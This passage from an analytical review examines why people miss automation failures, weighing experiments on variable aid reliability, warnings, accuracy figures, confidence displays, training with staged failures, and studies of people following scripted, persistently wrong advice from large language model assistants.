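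Benk and Sokol also describe following an AI's advice as a form of delegation, a strategy people often choose before a particular case comes up so that they have less to think about later. Checking one list of invoices in 20 is such a strategy, and it can be a good one even though it will sometimes let an error through. People find this hard to accept after something has gone wrong. Benk and Sokol admit that most people would think it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after a head injury, however well she had reasoned. Similarly, an accident investigator who already knows which warning the crew missed is probably tempted to call the crew complacent.

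## Whether variation itself makes the difference

People whose aid alternated in reliability may have caught more of its failures because the alternation gave them a better reason to check. In the gauge experiments they caught 82 per cent of failures, while people with a steady aid caught 33 per cent, and Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the difference to the variation itself. But an aid's reliability can't vary without other things changing too, and any of these might have kept people alert.

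### What changes when reliability varies

Suppose an erratic postman misdelivers two letters one week and seven the next, and keeps alternating, while a steady postman misdelivers four or five every week. Over a year they make about the same number of mistakes. But the erratic postman's mistakes come in bunches, so a resident who has just found one is likely to find another soon. His bad weeks also stand out against his good ones. A resident who moves in during a bad week starts with a lower opinion of him than one who arrives in a good week. A resident who works out the pattern knows which weeks to watch.

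The gauge experiments changed all of this at once, along with the number of failures. People with an alternating aid had 45 failures to catch. People with steady aids also had 45 on average, but none of them had an aid that matched the alternating aid's average reliability of about 72 per cent. Singh's 1997 follow-up compared the alternating aid only with the steadily good one, so people with the alternating aid had more than twice as many failures to catch.

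A fairer comparison would hold the total number of failures at 45 and change only when they come. The aid could fail four or five times in every block. It could alternate between two and seven failures per block, as in the original experiment. Or it could fail twice in each of the first eight blocks and then 14 and 15 times in the last two, which is close to a breakdown. The four views make different predictions about how many failures people would catch.

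| View | Spread evenly | Alternating | Late burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady reliability makes people stop checking | Few, throughout | Many, and more as time goes on | Few, even when the burst begins |
| People must see an aid fail | Many, once they have recognised a failure | The same | The same |
| Trust follows outcomes | A middling share, throughout | A larger share in bad blocks than in good ones | Few at first, then many |
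| People check when it is worth it | Many or few, depending on the stakes | A larger share in bad blocks, if people can tell which those are | Few at first, then many, once people notice the change |

The Berlin group's view implies that the timing hardly matters, because all three schedules include failures in the first block and a person needs to recognise only one. The trust view and the cost rule match on most of the table, because under both, people respond to how often the aid fails. They differ when the stakes change. If the consequences of missing a failure became ten times as bad, people would check more under the cost rule, even if they trusted the aid as much as before.

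### How far the number of failures explains it

The simplest explanation is that people watch an aid more closely the more often it fails. The small original experiment is evidence against this, but May and colleagues (1993) and Bagheri and Jamieson both found that people caught more failures when an aid was less reliable.

Bagheri and Jamieson's replication therefore supports only part of the original claim. It is good evidence that people neglect an aid with steady, high reliability more than one whose reliability alternates, but much weaker evidence that they neglect a steady aid more whatever its level of reliability, as the idea of premature commitment requires.

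A larger experiment, reported in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), found almost no effect of reliability. The 96 participants monitored several automated displays at once and caught about the same share of failures whether a display was 70, 85 or 95 per cent reliable. They did worse when their workload was high, and they overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms.

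Eye tracking showed that they also divided their attention roughly equally between the displays. If a failure did equal harm on each display, someone following the cost rule would have looked most at the one that failed most. Perhaps people couldn't tell which display that was, or found it easier to look at each in turn. Either way, having a good aid and a poor one side by side didn't lead them to watch the poor one more. The contrast between one aid's good and bad periods may work differently, since a person experiences it over time and in the same place, but this result is a reason not to assume that it has an effect.

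### Bunches and contrasts

The bunching of failures alone can't explain the alternating aid's advantage. That aid failed about every 86 seconds on average in a bad block, and the steadily poor aid failed just as often in every block. If finding one failure keeps a person alert for the next minute or two, people using the steadily poor aid should have stayed alert for the whole session.

Bunching might still help through its effect on trust. Seven of every nine failures of the alternating aid came in bad blocks, so a person whose trust fell during those blocks would be most watchful when most of the failures occurred. The simplified version of Gao and Lee's model, in which each result moves trust a fraction k of the way towards 1 or 0, gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter.

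With k at 0.1, trust in the alternating aid would rise to about 0.83 by the end of a good block and fall to about 0.61 by the end of a bad one. But many failures would happen before trust had time to fall. Trust at the moments when the aid fails would average 0.71, compared with 0.72 for an aid whose failures are spread evenly. Even if people learn quickly, with k at 0.3, the average would be 0.67. To explain a gap between 33 and 82 per cent, a difference of one to five points in trust would have to make an enormous difference to how closely people watch. The calculation also makes the explanation look more plausible than it should, because it assumes that people learn of every failure.

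I think another clue in the original results is the most useful for separating the views. After the fourth block, people with the alternating aid caught more than 80 per cent of failures on average. If the researchers divided people evenly, half were in a good block at any time and half in a bad one. If the average is also of each person's percentage, those in a good block must have caught more than 60 per cent, even if those in a bad block caught every failure. People with the steadily good aid faced the same two failures per block and did far worse.

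People with the alternating aid apparently stayed watchful when it was doing well, and they kept their lead after the researchers switched it off. We would expect this if variation keeps people from settling on a fixed idea of the aid, but not if they simply relax in good periods and become alert in bad ones. However, this inference depends on how the researchers calculated the average. If they pooled all the failures instead, people could have caught nearly 80 per cent by finding every failure in the bad blocks and none in the good ones.

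Staying watchful in a good period can also be sensible. The bookkeeper from the previous section had reason to keep checking one list in 20 in case her program got worse. Someone who has already seen an aid get worse and recover has a stronger reason to keep checking than someone whose aid has never changed. On this account, people with the alternating aid had learned that its reliability could change, and were no more open-minded than the others.

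A companion experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson fits this account. It concerned aids whose reliability depends on the context, as a car's lane-keeping system might do worse in heavy rain. *Automation induced complacency potential* cites it as evidence that people are more likely to neglect a reliable aid when nobody explains how it behaves. That claim is weaker than saying an explanation makes people watch a steady aid as closely as an alternating one. But if an explanation makes people watch a steady aid any more closely, then variation isn't the only thing that can. Variation may work partly by showing people what an explanation would have told them.

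### Aids that get better or worse

Most research on trust has relied on questionnaires given at the end of an experiment, which *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) calls a "snapshot" view. A snapshot can't show whether people adjust their trust as an aid changes. Researchers at Dalhousie University have since run a series of experiments in which an aid slowly improves or declines and people rate their trust every few minutes.

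In the first of these, published by Rittenberg and colleagues in 2024, 98 people judged whether pictures made of blue and orange squares had more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the ratio was 51 to 49. An aid recommended an answer. For some people, the aid was right on 50 per cent of the first 50 pictures, no better than chance, and improved by ten percentage points with each further set of 50 until it was always right. For the others, it was always right at first and declined to 50 per cent.

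Trust fell in both groups. People whose aid was getting worse lost trust only after a delay, while those whose aid was improving kept losing trust even after it had become perfect. *Most people don't trust automation*, the Dalhousie University laboratory's own account, suggests that the second group learned early on to ignore the aid and then couldn't tell that it had improved, because nobody told them which answers were correct.

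The aid's initial reliability seems to matter a good deal. When Rittenberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 people and an aid that began at 70 per cent, trust rose as the aid improved. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues also found that people adjust their trust to a system's accuracy. Trust fell when accuracy was below about 70 per cent and rose when it was above. So people can follow changes in reliability, at least when the aid is never so bad that they dismiss it altogether.

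In the first experiment, people's accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability even though their trust didn't, which suggested that they were still using its advice. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured this directly. Participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The researchers defined dependence as

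dependence = times the person switched to the aid's answer ÷ times the aid disagreed with the person's first answer

They recruited 139 people online and excluded those who had scored below 56.7 per cent on their first answers, which left 40 in each group. This time trust stayed flat in both groups. Dependence tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it declined. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. The estimated slopes were 0.02 and −0.03 per block, so dependence changed by perhaps 10 to 15 percentage points over the session, while reliability changed by 50.

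Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. But participants may simply not have noticed the aid's reliability changing. Suppose a woman gets 70 per cent of the pictures right on her own. When the aid disagrees with her, she switches 60 per cent of the time if her first answer was wrong and 45 per cent of the time if it was right, because she tends to feel less sure when she is wrong. If the aid is no better than a coin toss, she is wrong in 30 per cent of their disagreements, and her dependence (how often she switches when they disagree) is about 50 per cent. If the aid is perfect, she is wrong in all of them, and her dependence is 60 per cent.

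Her dependence has gone up by ten points although she has treated the aid the same way throughout. Her final accuracy has also gone up, from about 63 to 88 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we can't tell from either measure whether people detected the change in the aid.

The lack of feedback could explain why trust didn't follow reliability. So in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told people the correct answer after every picture. Eighty people recruited online each judged 300 pictures, again with an aid whose reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent or fell from 100 to 50. The researchers expected trust to follow the aid's reliability now that people could see every error.

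Trust didn't change significantly as the aid declined in one group or improved in the other. People whose aid had started out perfect trusted it more than the group whose aid improved. Performance again followed the aid's reliability, and did so more closely in the group that started with a perfect aid. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as a sign of complacency in that group, though anyone who keeps following a declining aid, even partly, will do worse as it declines.

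This counts against the view that trust follows outcomes, because people saw a perfect aid become no more accurate than a coin toss. I wouldn't give up the view on this evidence, though, because people answered the same trust question 30 times, and some may have stopped thinking about it and left the slider where it was. The group difference may also be less certain than it looks. The researchers tested it with 452 degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent pieces of evidence), but only 80 people took part, so the analysis seems to have treated repeated ratings by one person as if they came from different people.

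If the result holds up, it partly supports the idea of premature commitment, because first impressions lasted, as Langer would have predicted. But they lasted even though the aid's reliability kept changing, which counts against the claim that change keeps them from hardening. A defender of the idea could answer that a slow decline is easier to overlook than a swing of 31 points every ten minutes, and that people learn something different from an aid that gets worse and then recovers than from one that only gets worse.

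These experiments are also limited as evidence about the gauges. None included an aid with steady reliability, so they can't show whether people do better with a variable one. Participants had no other work competing for their attention, and the researchers measured trust and agreement with the aid instead of how closely people watched it.

### How quickly people notice a change

If variation helps because people recognise that an aid has changed, they must be able to recognise the change. Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, tested this with 20 students who watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. It put 25, 50 or 75 per cent of them in the correct bin. Students pressed a button when they felt they understood how reliable the robot was, and its reliability then rose, fell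 or stayed the same. They pressed again when they noticed a change, and a third time when they were confident of the new level. Finally, they reported whether reliability had gone up or down. At any stage they could answer that nothing had changed.

Students decided quickly, typically after watching the robot sort five to seven objects, and they were often wrong. They answered correctly in 66.7 per cent of trials when reliability had changed by 50 points and in 47.9 per cent when it had changed by 25. When reliability had not changed, they were right only 36.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the three answers.

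Furuya and colleagues argue that students did worse than they would have by simple counting. When the robot's success rate rose from 50 to 75 per cent, they calculate, someone who watched six objects and reported a rise after at least four successes would be right 83 per cent of the time, whereas students were right 50 per cent of the time. But someone using that rule would also report a rise 34 per cent of the time when the robot had stayed at 50 per cent. Six objects are too few for anyone to detect such a rise reliably, and the students' main mistake was to stop so soon. Those who watched for longer tended to be right more often.

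Students typically noticed that the robot had got worse one object sooner than they noticed that it had got better, but the difference wasn't significant. If failures weighed much more heavily than successes in people's minds, a decline should have been easier to spot.

The alternating aid's reliability changed by 31 points, closer to the smaller of the two changes in the robot experiment. It handled a malfunction about every 37 seconds, so five to seven of them would take between three and four and a half minutes of a ten-minute block. People would have time to adapt to each switch, but their judgements would probably be unreliable, particularly as they had two other tasks and got no feedback on the failures they missed. They seem unlikely to have tracked the aid's good and bad periods accurately, and may have had only a vague sense that it was sometimes worse, but that may have been enough.

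The students' errors also suggest that a steady aid may not look steady. They had been told to look for changes, and they found them in random runs of successes and failures even when nothing had changed. An aid with a constant reliability of 72 per cent would have such runs too, and a user looking for changes might well come to think it erratic. People in the gauge experiments were not told to look for changes, and perhaps their expectations of the aid mattered as much as the pattern of its failures.

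### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The number of failures probably has some effect, but it doesn't explain why people with the steadily poor aid did so badly in the original experiment. The bunching of failures explains little by itself, and neither does trust that rises and falls with each result. I find it most plausible that people who have seen an aid get worse and recover stay on guard afterwards. It is still unclear whether they do so because they never formed a fixed idea of the aid or because they correctly inferred that it might change again. The role of the order of good and bad periods is also unclear.

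A better experiment would keep the three tasks and give everyone 45 failures over ten blocks, in one of six arrangements:

- four or five failures per block, spread out
- four or five failures per block, all within two or three minutes
- two and seven failures in alternate blocks
- the same good and bad blocks in random order
- five good blocks followed by five bad ones
- five bad blocks followed by five good ones

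If bunching matters, people should do better when each block's failures come close together than when they are spread out. If regular alternation helps because people learn to predict the bad blocks, a random order should remove the benefit. If a single change is enough to make people more watchful, the groups with one switch should do about as well as those with many. Any difference between the two one-switch groups would show the effect of order.

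Everyone would then do two more blocks with the same failures at the same moments, so differences in the test couldn't affect the comparison. Throughout, an eye tracker would record how often people looked at the gauges. At the end, the researchers would ask people how reliable the aid had been and whether its reliability had changed. Asking earlier might prompt them to watch for changes, as it seems to have done with the robot.

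The experiment would need many more people than the original 24. If individual detection scores had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, each group would need about 63 people, or nearly 380 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference of 15 points between two groups.

To test whether people with an alternating aid stay watchful because they expect another change, the researchers could add a group with the evenly spread failures and tell them that the aid's reliability might change at any time. If expecting a change keeps people watchful, this group should watch almost as closely as people with an alternating aid. If a steady aid dulls people's attention whatever they expect of it, the group should start out alert and then neglect the gauges like everyone else with a steady aid.

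## Whether being told can replace experience

In the Berlin experiments, every student heard that the aid could fail, and those who had also seen it fail checked a little more. But people can learn much more about an aid than that it can fail. Suppose a pharmacy buys a scanner that reads the labels on medicine bottles. The manager could warn her staff that it sometimes misreads labels, give them an accuracy figure, such as two misread labels in 100, or explain when it fails, perhaps on creased labels. The scanner could also show a confidence value with each reading, such as "60 per cent sure".

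A pharmacist can choose which labels to read herself if she knows that the scanner has trouble with creased ones, or if it shows an accurate confidence value for each label. The warning and the accuracy figure apply equally to every bottle, so they may change her opinion of the scanner but don't help her choose.

### Warnings and orders to verify

People still make many errors with an automated aid after a general warning that it can fail. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced what needed doing. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and the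 map were always right. On average, the students with the aid still missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Students without the aid missed an average of only 0.2 of the six events that it left unannounced.

The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but Skitka's students afterwards guessed about 81 per cent, which means they thought it missed events about three times as often as it did. Zhang and colleagues report that people often underestimate imperfect aids. Many of the students still relied on the aid as if it hardly ever missed an event. Lowering people's opinion of an aid is evidently not enough to make them watch it closely.

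In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (r = −0.44), although her text describes the opposite relationship. Even if the table is right, students' low opinion of the aid may have resulted from checking rather than caused it, because those who checked more would have caught more of the aid's mistakes.

Skitka then tried stronger measures on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. She told some that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. She told the remaining students that they must check too, and explained what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half the students in each group saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

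The order to check, the word "Verify" and a second crew member each made no reliable difference, but the explanation reduced commission errors. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 among those who only had to check and 3.84 among those for whom checking was optional. This is a partial exception to the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review that instructing people can't prevent automation bias, though students who received the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

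The result is also less secure than it looks, because Skitka reports an F statistic of 12.80 for the effect of training, which is too large for the averages and spreads she gives. With 32 crews in each group, those averages and spreads give an F of about 3.8 and a p-value of about 0.03. On that calculation, crews given the explanation did better than crews given the mildest briefing, but their advantage over crews simply ordered to check could easily be chance.

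None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction on the screen gives people a cue to apply the briefing, while an unannounced event does not. To catch such an event, they have to keep checking the gauges for the whole session while steering with a joystick, and an explanation of omission errors doesn't make that easier. The word "Verify" appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't show which were wrong.

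### Accuracy figures

People learn more from a figure than from a warning, but the figure they are given may not be the one they need for their decision. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people looked for naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers kept it right on 83 per cent of images but varied its errors. In every 100 images, it made either 6 false alarms and 11 misses or 12 false alarms and 5 misses. The researchers told half the participants the false-alarm rate before each round.

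The informed participants trusted the aid more. They were about equally ready to report a mine under both settings, while the uninformed ones reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms. But the information didn't make participants better at telling mines from rocks. They got 81 or 82 per cent of images right with the aid, which was slightly below the aid's own accuracy and no better than the 84 per cent in their second round without it.

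The rise in trust is odd, because the briefing made the aid sound worse than it was. According to the script, the aid would give a false alarm on 24 per cent of trials at the higher setting, but it did so on 24 per cent of the images without a mine, which is 12 per cent of all trials. People may trust an aid more when somebody seems to know how it behaves.

A participant needed to know how likely the aid was to be right about the image in front of her. The experiment's numbers show this probability.

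| | 6 false alarms, 11 misses | 12 false alarms, 5 misses |
|---|---|---|
| The aid marks a mine and is right | 39 of 45 (87%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |
| The aid marks nothing but there is a mine | 11 of 55 (20%) | 5 of 43 (12%) |

At the lower false-alarm setting, the unmarked images need closer checking, since one in five contains a mine. At the higher setting, more of the rectangles are wrong. Few people could work this out from a false-alarm rate. In another experiment, 60 people did a simulated surveillance task with an automated aid. Those who were told either the aid's overall reliability or the chance that a given signal from it was right used it more appropriately and scored higher than those who were told its rates of hits and correct rejections.

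Being told a reliability figure can also shape people's opinion of an aid for days without much changing how they use it. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers describe warehouse experiments that lasted two days and four days. People who had been told too low a figure still underrated the aid at the end. But the groups differed little in how much they used the aid, and use generally stayed the same or grew as people got used to it.

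When a stated figure conflicts with what people have observed themselves, they often go by their own observations. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) draws this conclusion from earlier controlled studies, adding that early information can still influence what people think later. The paper's own experiment examined a different kind of disclosure, in which people were told about an aid's limits.

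### Saying when the aid is likely to fail

The best evidence that words alone can improve failure detection comes from simulated air traffic control. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) gave people an aid that found and resolved conflicts between aircraft but missed one. Participants saw no earlier failures from which to learn the aid's reliability, so the researchers told them what to expect. They told some participants that reliability would stay constant and others that it would vary. The miss came when participants expected either high or low reliability.

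People were better at detecting the miss when they expected low reliability, which counts against the strongest version of the Berlin view. Skitka's warnings did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because they gave people no reason to watch more closely at any particular time.

However, the experiment compared expecting high reliability with expecting low reliability, so people may have watched more closely when they expected trouble, or they may have relaxed when they expected none. If they relaxed, a manual that describes when an aid fails could lead people to neglect it in conditions the manual leaves out. A driver who reads that her lane-keeping system struggles in heavy rain may watch it carefully in the rain and neglect it in sunshine, where a faded road marking could also cause it to fail. Bagheri and Jamieson's work on aids that depend on context suggests the same conclusion as this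 experiment, but it doesn't remove that worry.

Bowden and colleagues found that people trusted the aid more when they expected high reliability, but trust also grew over the session until the aid failed. An hour without failures can evidently reduce the effect of a briefing.

Ventura and colleagues tested a less usable kind of account with 418 people in Britain. Participants looked at 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI model's score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. Beforehand, some saw no example predictions, while others saw confident examples, unconfident ones or one of each. A further group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot.

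The researchers expected this last disclosure to bring people's trust closest to the model's actual performance. It changed only people's case-by-case ratings, and it did so inconsistently and only in comparison with people who had seen no examples. It had no effect on a general trust questionnaire after the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences. This isn't surprising, since any photograph might be slightly blurred or rotated, so participants who knew about the weakness still couldn't tell which of the 15 predictions were wrong because of it.

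Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people met mattered much more than the briefing. The set of 15 images a person saw accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in how far their trust was from the model's performance, while the briefing added about 3 per cent. But much of that difference may come from how they measured trust against performance. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, people whose model was right 70 per cent of the time would seem perfectly calibrated, and people whose model was right 50 per cent of the time would be 20 points out, though nobody had learned anything from the cases. In the raw trust ratings, the set of images accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation and the briefing for another 5.

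Participants also did not get closer to the model's performance as they went along, as the researchers had predicted. They had little chance to, because nobody told them which predictions were correct. They used the aid 15 times without directly experiencing its failures.

### A confidence value for each case

McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), argued that people follow bad advice partly because they know only an aid's overall reliability, which doesn't help them decide whether to trust it in a particular case. They gave pilots a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its ability to do the task, which helped them judge when to follow the aid's advice.

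Later results are mixed. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles in which confidence information did not improve the accuracy or speed of people's decisions, their workload or their trust. Earlier experiments by Bartlett and McCarley had also found no gain in accuracy. But Wiczorek and Manzey found that people did better with alarms that showed how likely a problem was than with alarms that were only on or off.

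The successful experiments may have worked because people also had a second task. A confidence value helps someone who has time to check only one recommendation in five decide which one to check, but it saves no effort for someone who can check them all. This is a guess made after the results were in, and nobody seems to have tested it by giving the same people the same aid with and without a second task. It does fit the cost rule and the finding that people neglect the gauges only when they have other work.

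Confidence values carry their own risk, because an aid can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Ventura and colleagues included one confident but wrong prediction in every set of images. A pharmacist who reads a label herself only when the scanner reports low confidence is relying on it both to read labels and to flag its own errors, so she will miss any error it makes with high confidence.

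### What ordinary use teaches

If telling people about failures works so unevenly, it is tempting to let them learn by using the aid. But most users of a good aid will meet few failures or none. If an aid fails in a share p of cases, independently each time, then

chance of meeting no failure in n uses = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Failure rate | No failure in 20 uses | No failure in 100 uses | No failure in 500 uses |
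|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Suppose 300 pharmacists each read 20 labels with a scanner that misreads 2 per cent of labels. About 200 will see no mistakes. The other 100 or so will see an average of 1.2 each, a failure rate of 6 per cent. Nobody will see the true rate, because even one mistake in 20 is 5 per cent. Two-thirds will think the scanner is better than it is and the rest will think it is much worse, even if they all reason sensibly from what they have seen.

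The figures in the table also hold only if people recognise every failure. In the gauge experiments, people with the steady aid recognised only a third. At that rate, about 51 per cent of people, rather than 13 per cent, would be unaware of any failure after 100 uses of an aid that fails 2 per cent of the time.

Psychologists who study risky choices have found a related difference called the description-experience gap. Someone who reads that a gamble has a 2 per cent chance of a large loss tends to take that loss seriously, but someone who learns about the gamble by trying it repeatedly tends to give the loss too little weight, partly because she has seldom or never experienced it. Hertwig and colleagues did the best-known work on this in 2004. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, applied the idea to warnings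 about phishing, in which fraudsters imitate trusted websites or senders.

This seems to contradict the Berlin experiments, where experience made people more careful than description did, because the two lines of research mean different things by "experience". The Berlin group made sure that its students encountered a failure and recognized it. In the gambling experiments, people saw whatever outcomes chance produced, which often included no rare losses. Seeing an aid fail may well make a person more careful than a warning does, while using one for a month without incident makes her less careful. Staff who are expected to learn on the job will mostly get the second kind of experience.

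After using an aid, Skitka's students gave failures too little weight in what they did, as the gambling research would suggest. When asked, however, they estimated that the aid was worse than it was. Those estimates seem not to fit, but the gap concerns how people choose, not what they estimate. The students also had plenty of chances to meet a failure, because their aid failed 12 times in 100 events.

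### Practising with failures

Unlike ordinary use, training can guarantee that everyone experiences a failure, but there is little evidence that the benefit lasts. In a later experiment by other researchers, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated plant. For some, the automation worked perfectly; for others, it detected faults but misdiagnosed them; and for the rest, it failed to detect them. A week later, all of them took a three-hour test that included a wrong diagnosis and a missed fault.

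People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues had found the same limit within a single experiment, so other researchers have now confirmed this part of the Berlin results over a longer interval. Partial training may even mislead people, since they learn to believe the announcements after hours of practice with correct ones.

The training experiences had also left people with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. The training may still have had an effect, since checking and trust changed separately in the Berlin experiments. But a week is short compared with the years people spend using such systems, so trainers have little basis for saying how often to repeat the exercise.

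Staged failures also distort people's estimates of how often an aid fails. In the Berlin training, the aid failed on two of ten practice faults, which suggests a failure rate of 20 per cent. If the real aid fails once in 100 cases, that overstates the risk twentyfold. The bookkeeper from the earlier example should check her lists only if more than one in 32 contains an error. After such training she would check every list, although at a real rate of one in 100 she should check none.

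She would eventually stop checking. If she keeps a simple count, her estimate starts at two failures in ten and falls with each correct list. After 54 correct lists in a row, it equals her threshold of two in 64, and the next correct list takes it below. With a few lists a day, that would take weeks. In a cockpit, the threshold would be so low that overestimating the risk would do little harm, and the greater danger is that the lesson's effect fades.

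Trainers could stage failures and also tell trainees how often the automation really fails. Trainees would learn what a wrong diagnosis looks like and how to find it from the staged failures, and how rarely to expect one from the stated rate. They would probably not act on the rate, though, because stated figures had little effect on use of the automation in the warehouse experiments.

### Matching the information to the reaction

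Telling people about automation is often enough to change how much they trust it. One sentence about false alarms raised trust, and a low accuracy figure lowered people's estimates for days. Trust is therefore the easiest reaction to influence but perhaps the least useful, because it can change while people keep overlooking the same failures.

Simply telling people to verify advice achieves little. Explaining the errors people make may help somewhat, and a confidence value may help those who are too busy to check everything. Neither can teach people to recognise a wrong diagnosis from the evidence, which probably takes practice.

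An explanation of when the aid is likely to fail is the only kind of information with good evidence that it helps people detect failures the aid doesn't announce. It could replace experience when failures are rare and their causes are known. However, the evidence comes from one experiment with one failure, and no participants learned from a staged failure instead. A direct comparison would give some people the explanation, some a staged failure and some both. The aid would then fail once when they expect it to and once when they don't.

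## Whether the findings hold for AI decision aids

In the gauge experiments, anyone who looked at the right dial within ten seconds could see that the pointer had moved, but someone who asks an AI assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong, even after rereading it.

The older experiments also made failures easy to learn from in other ways. On the simulated spacecraft, a person who accepted a wrong diagnosis soon saw that the alarm was still red. Each aid did one job, and nobody replaced it partway through. An AI assistant, by contrast, answers questions about tax, grammar and train times in the same fluent prose, and its developer updates it from time to time. Its user may not learn that an answer was wrong until months later, if ever. AI users do have one advantage, because they often have nothing else to do while reading an answer,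 whereas people working with the gauges and the spacecraft had other tasks to do at the same time.

All four explanations of why people notice some failures and miss others depend on people finding out at some point that the aid has failed. For instance, variation in an aid's quality can't keep a user on guard if she never notices it.

### Three kinds of variation

The aid in the gauge experiments did the same job in every block, so its reliability varied only over time. An AI assistant's reliability can also vary between kinds of task and between versions. It might get 95 per cent of grammar questions right but only 60 per cent of travel questions, and an update might reverse those figures.

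Suppose a teacher asks this assistant four grammar questions for every travel question in term time, and the reverse in the holidays. It answers 88 per cent of her questions correctly in term time and 67 per cent in the holidays. Its reliability seems to vary by 21 percentage points, although only her mix of questions has changed. She would do better to keep a separate estimate for each kind of question than a single one that rises and falls.

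People may not keep separate estimates of an AI's accuracy for different tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants corrected grammar, answered questions about pictures and planned trips with an AI whose answers the researchers had scripted so that its accuracy differed between tasks. Participants started each new task with expectations of the AI close to those they had at the end of the previous one.

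Someone who knows nothing about an assistant's travel planning can reasonably take its grammar corrections as a hint of how well it plans. But people who judge one task by another may trust a travel plan too much after a run of good grammar corrections, or doubt a grammar correction needlessly after a few bad travel plans. In the Berlin group's study, by contrast, students who had experienced missed alarms kept relying on the aid's diagnoses. They had practised with both functions, so they had less need to guess about one from the other.

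### Assistants that are always wrong

The most direct evidence on failures that people can't see comes from four experiments on advice from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues first asked each participant 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half the size it will be on day ten (the answer is day nine, though day five is tempting). The questions were hard enough that participants got about half right.

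Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue for either "true" or "false" in each conversation. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong one, and a "mixed" one did each half the time. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. The researchers warned all participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

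In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95 per cent of those with the helpful assistant switched to its answer, compared with 80 per cent for the mixed assistant and 61 per cent for the unhelpful one. The students had therefore learned something about their assistant, but not as much as they could have. When a question has only two answers, an assistant that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, so a student who had fully learned the pattern would have done the opposite of what the unhelpful assistant advised.

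The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. Four wrong answers in a row made almost no difference to the share who switched, which was 90 per cent for the helpful assistant, 88 per cent for the mixed one and 89 per cent for the unhelpful one.

That result has two weaknesses. The researchers ran the two experiments at different times, so the two groups of students may have differed. The fifth question was also one the student had been particularly unsure about, so nearly everyone switched, which left little room for a difference to appear. Jones and colleagues addressed both problems in the third experiment. They randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and made the fifth question the one each student had most confidently answered correctly. The assistant always argued for a wrong answer at the end. Half the students had conversations,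 and the other half saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct.

The table shows the share of students who gave up their correct answer for the assistant's wrong one.

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

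With feedback, a good record made the assistant 46 points more persuasive in conversation. Without feedback, students with the bad assistant followed it slightly more often than students with the good one, a difference that could easily be chance. Each of these two groups had about 50 students, so a good record without feedback could truly give an advantage of up to roughly ten points, but an advantage near 46 is very unlikely.

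Like the Berlin students, who got a run of correct diagnoses before a wrong one, these students had an assistant that was right four times and then failed. Accurate feedback confirming the four correct answers made them more likely to follow its first wrong answer. With that feedback, 67 per cent followed it, compared with 38 per cent without (first column).

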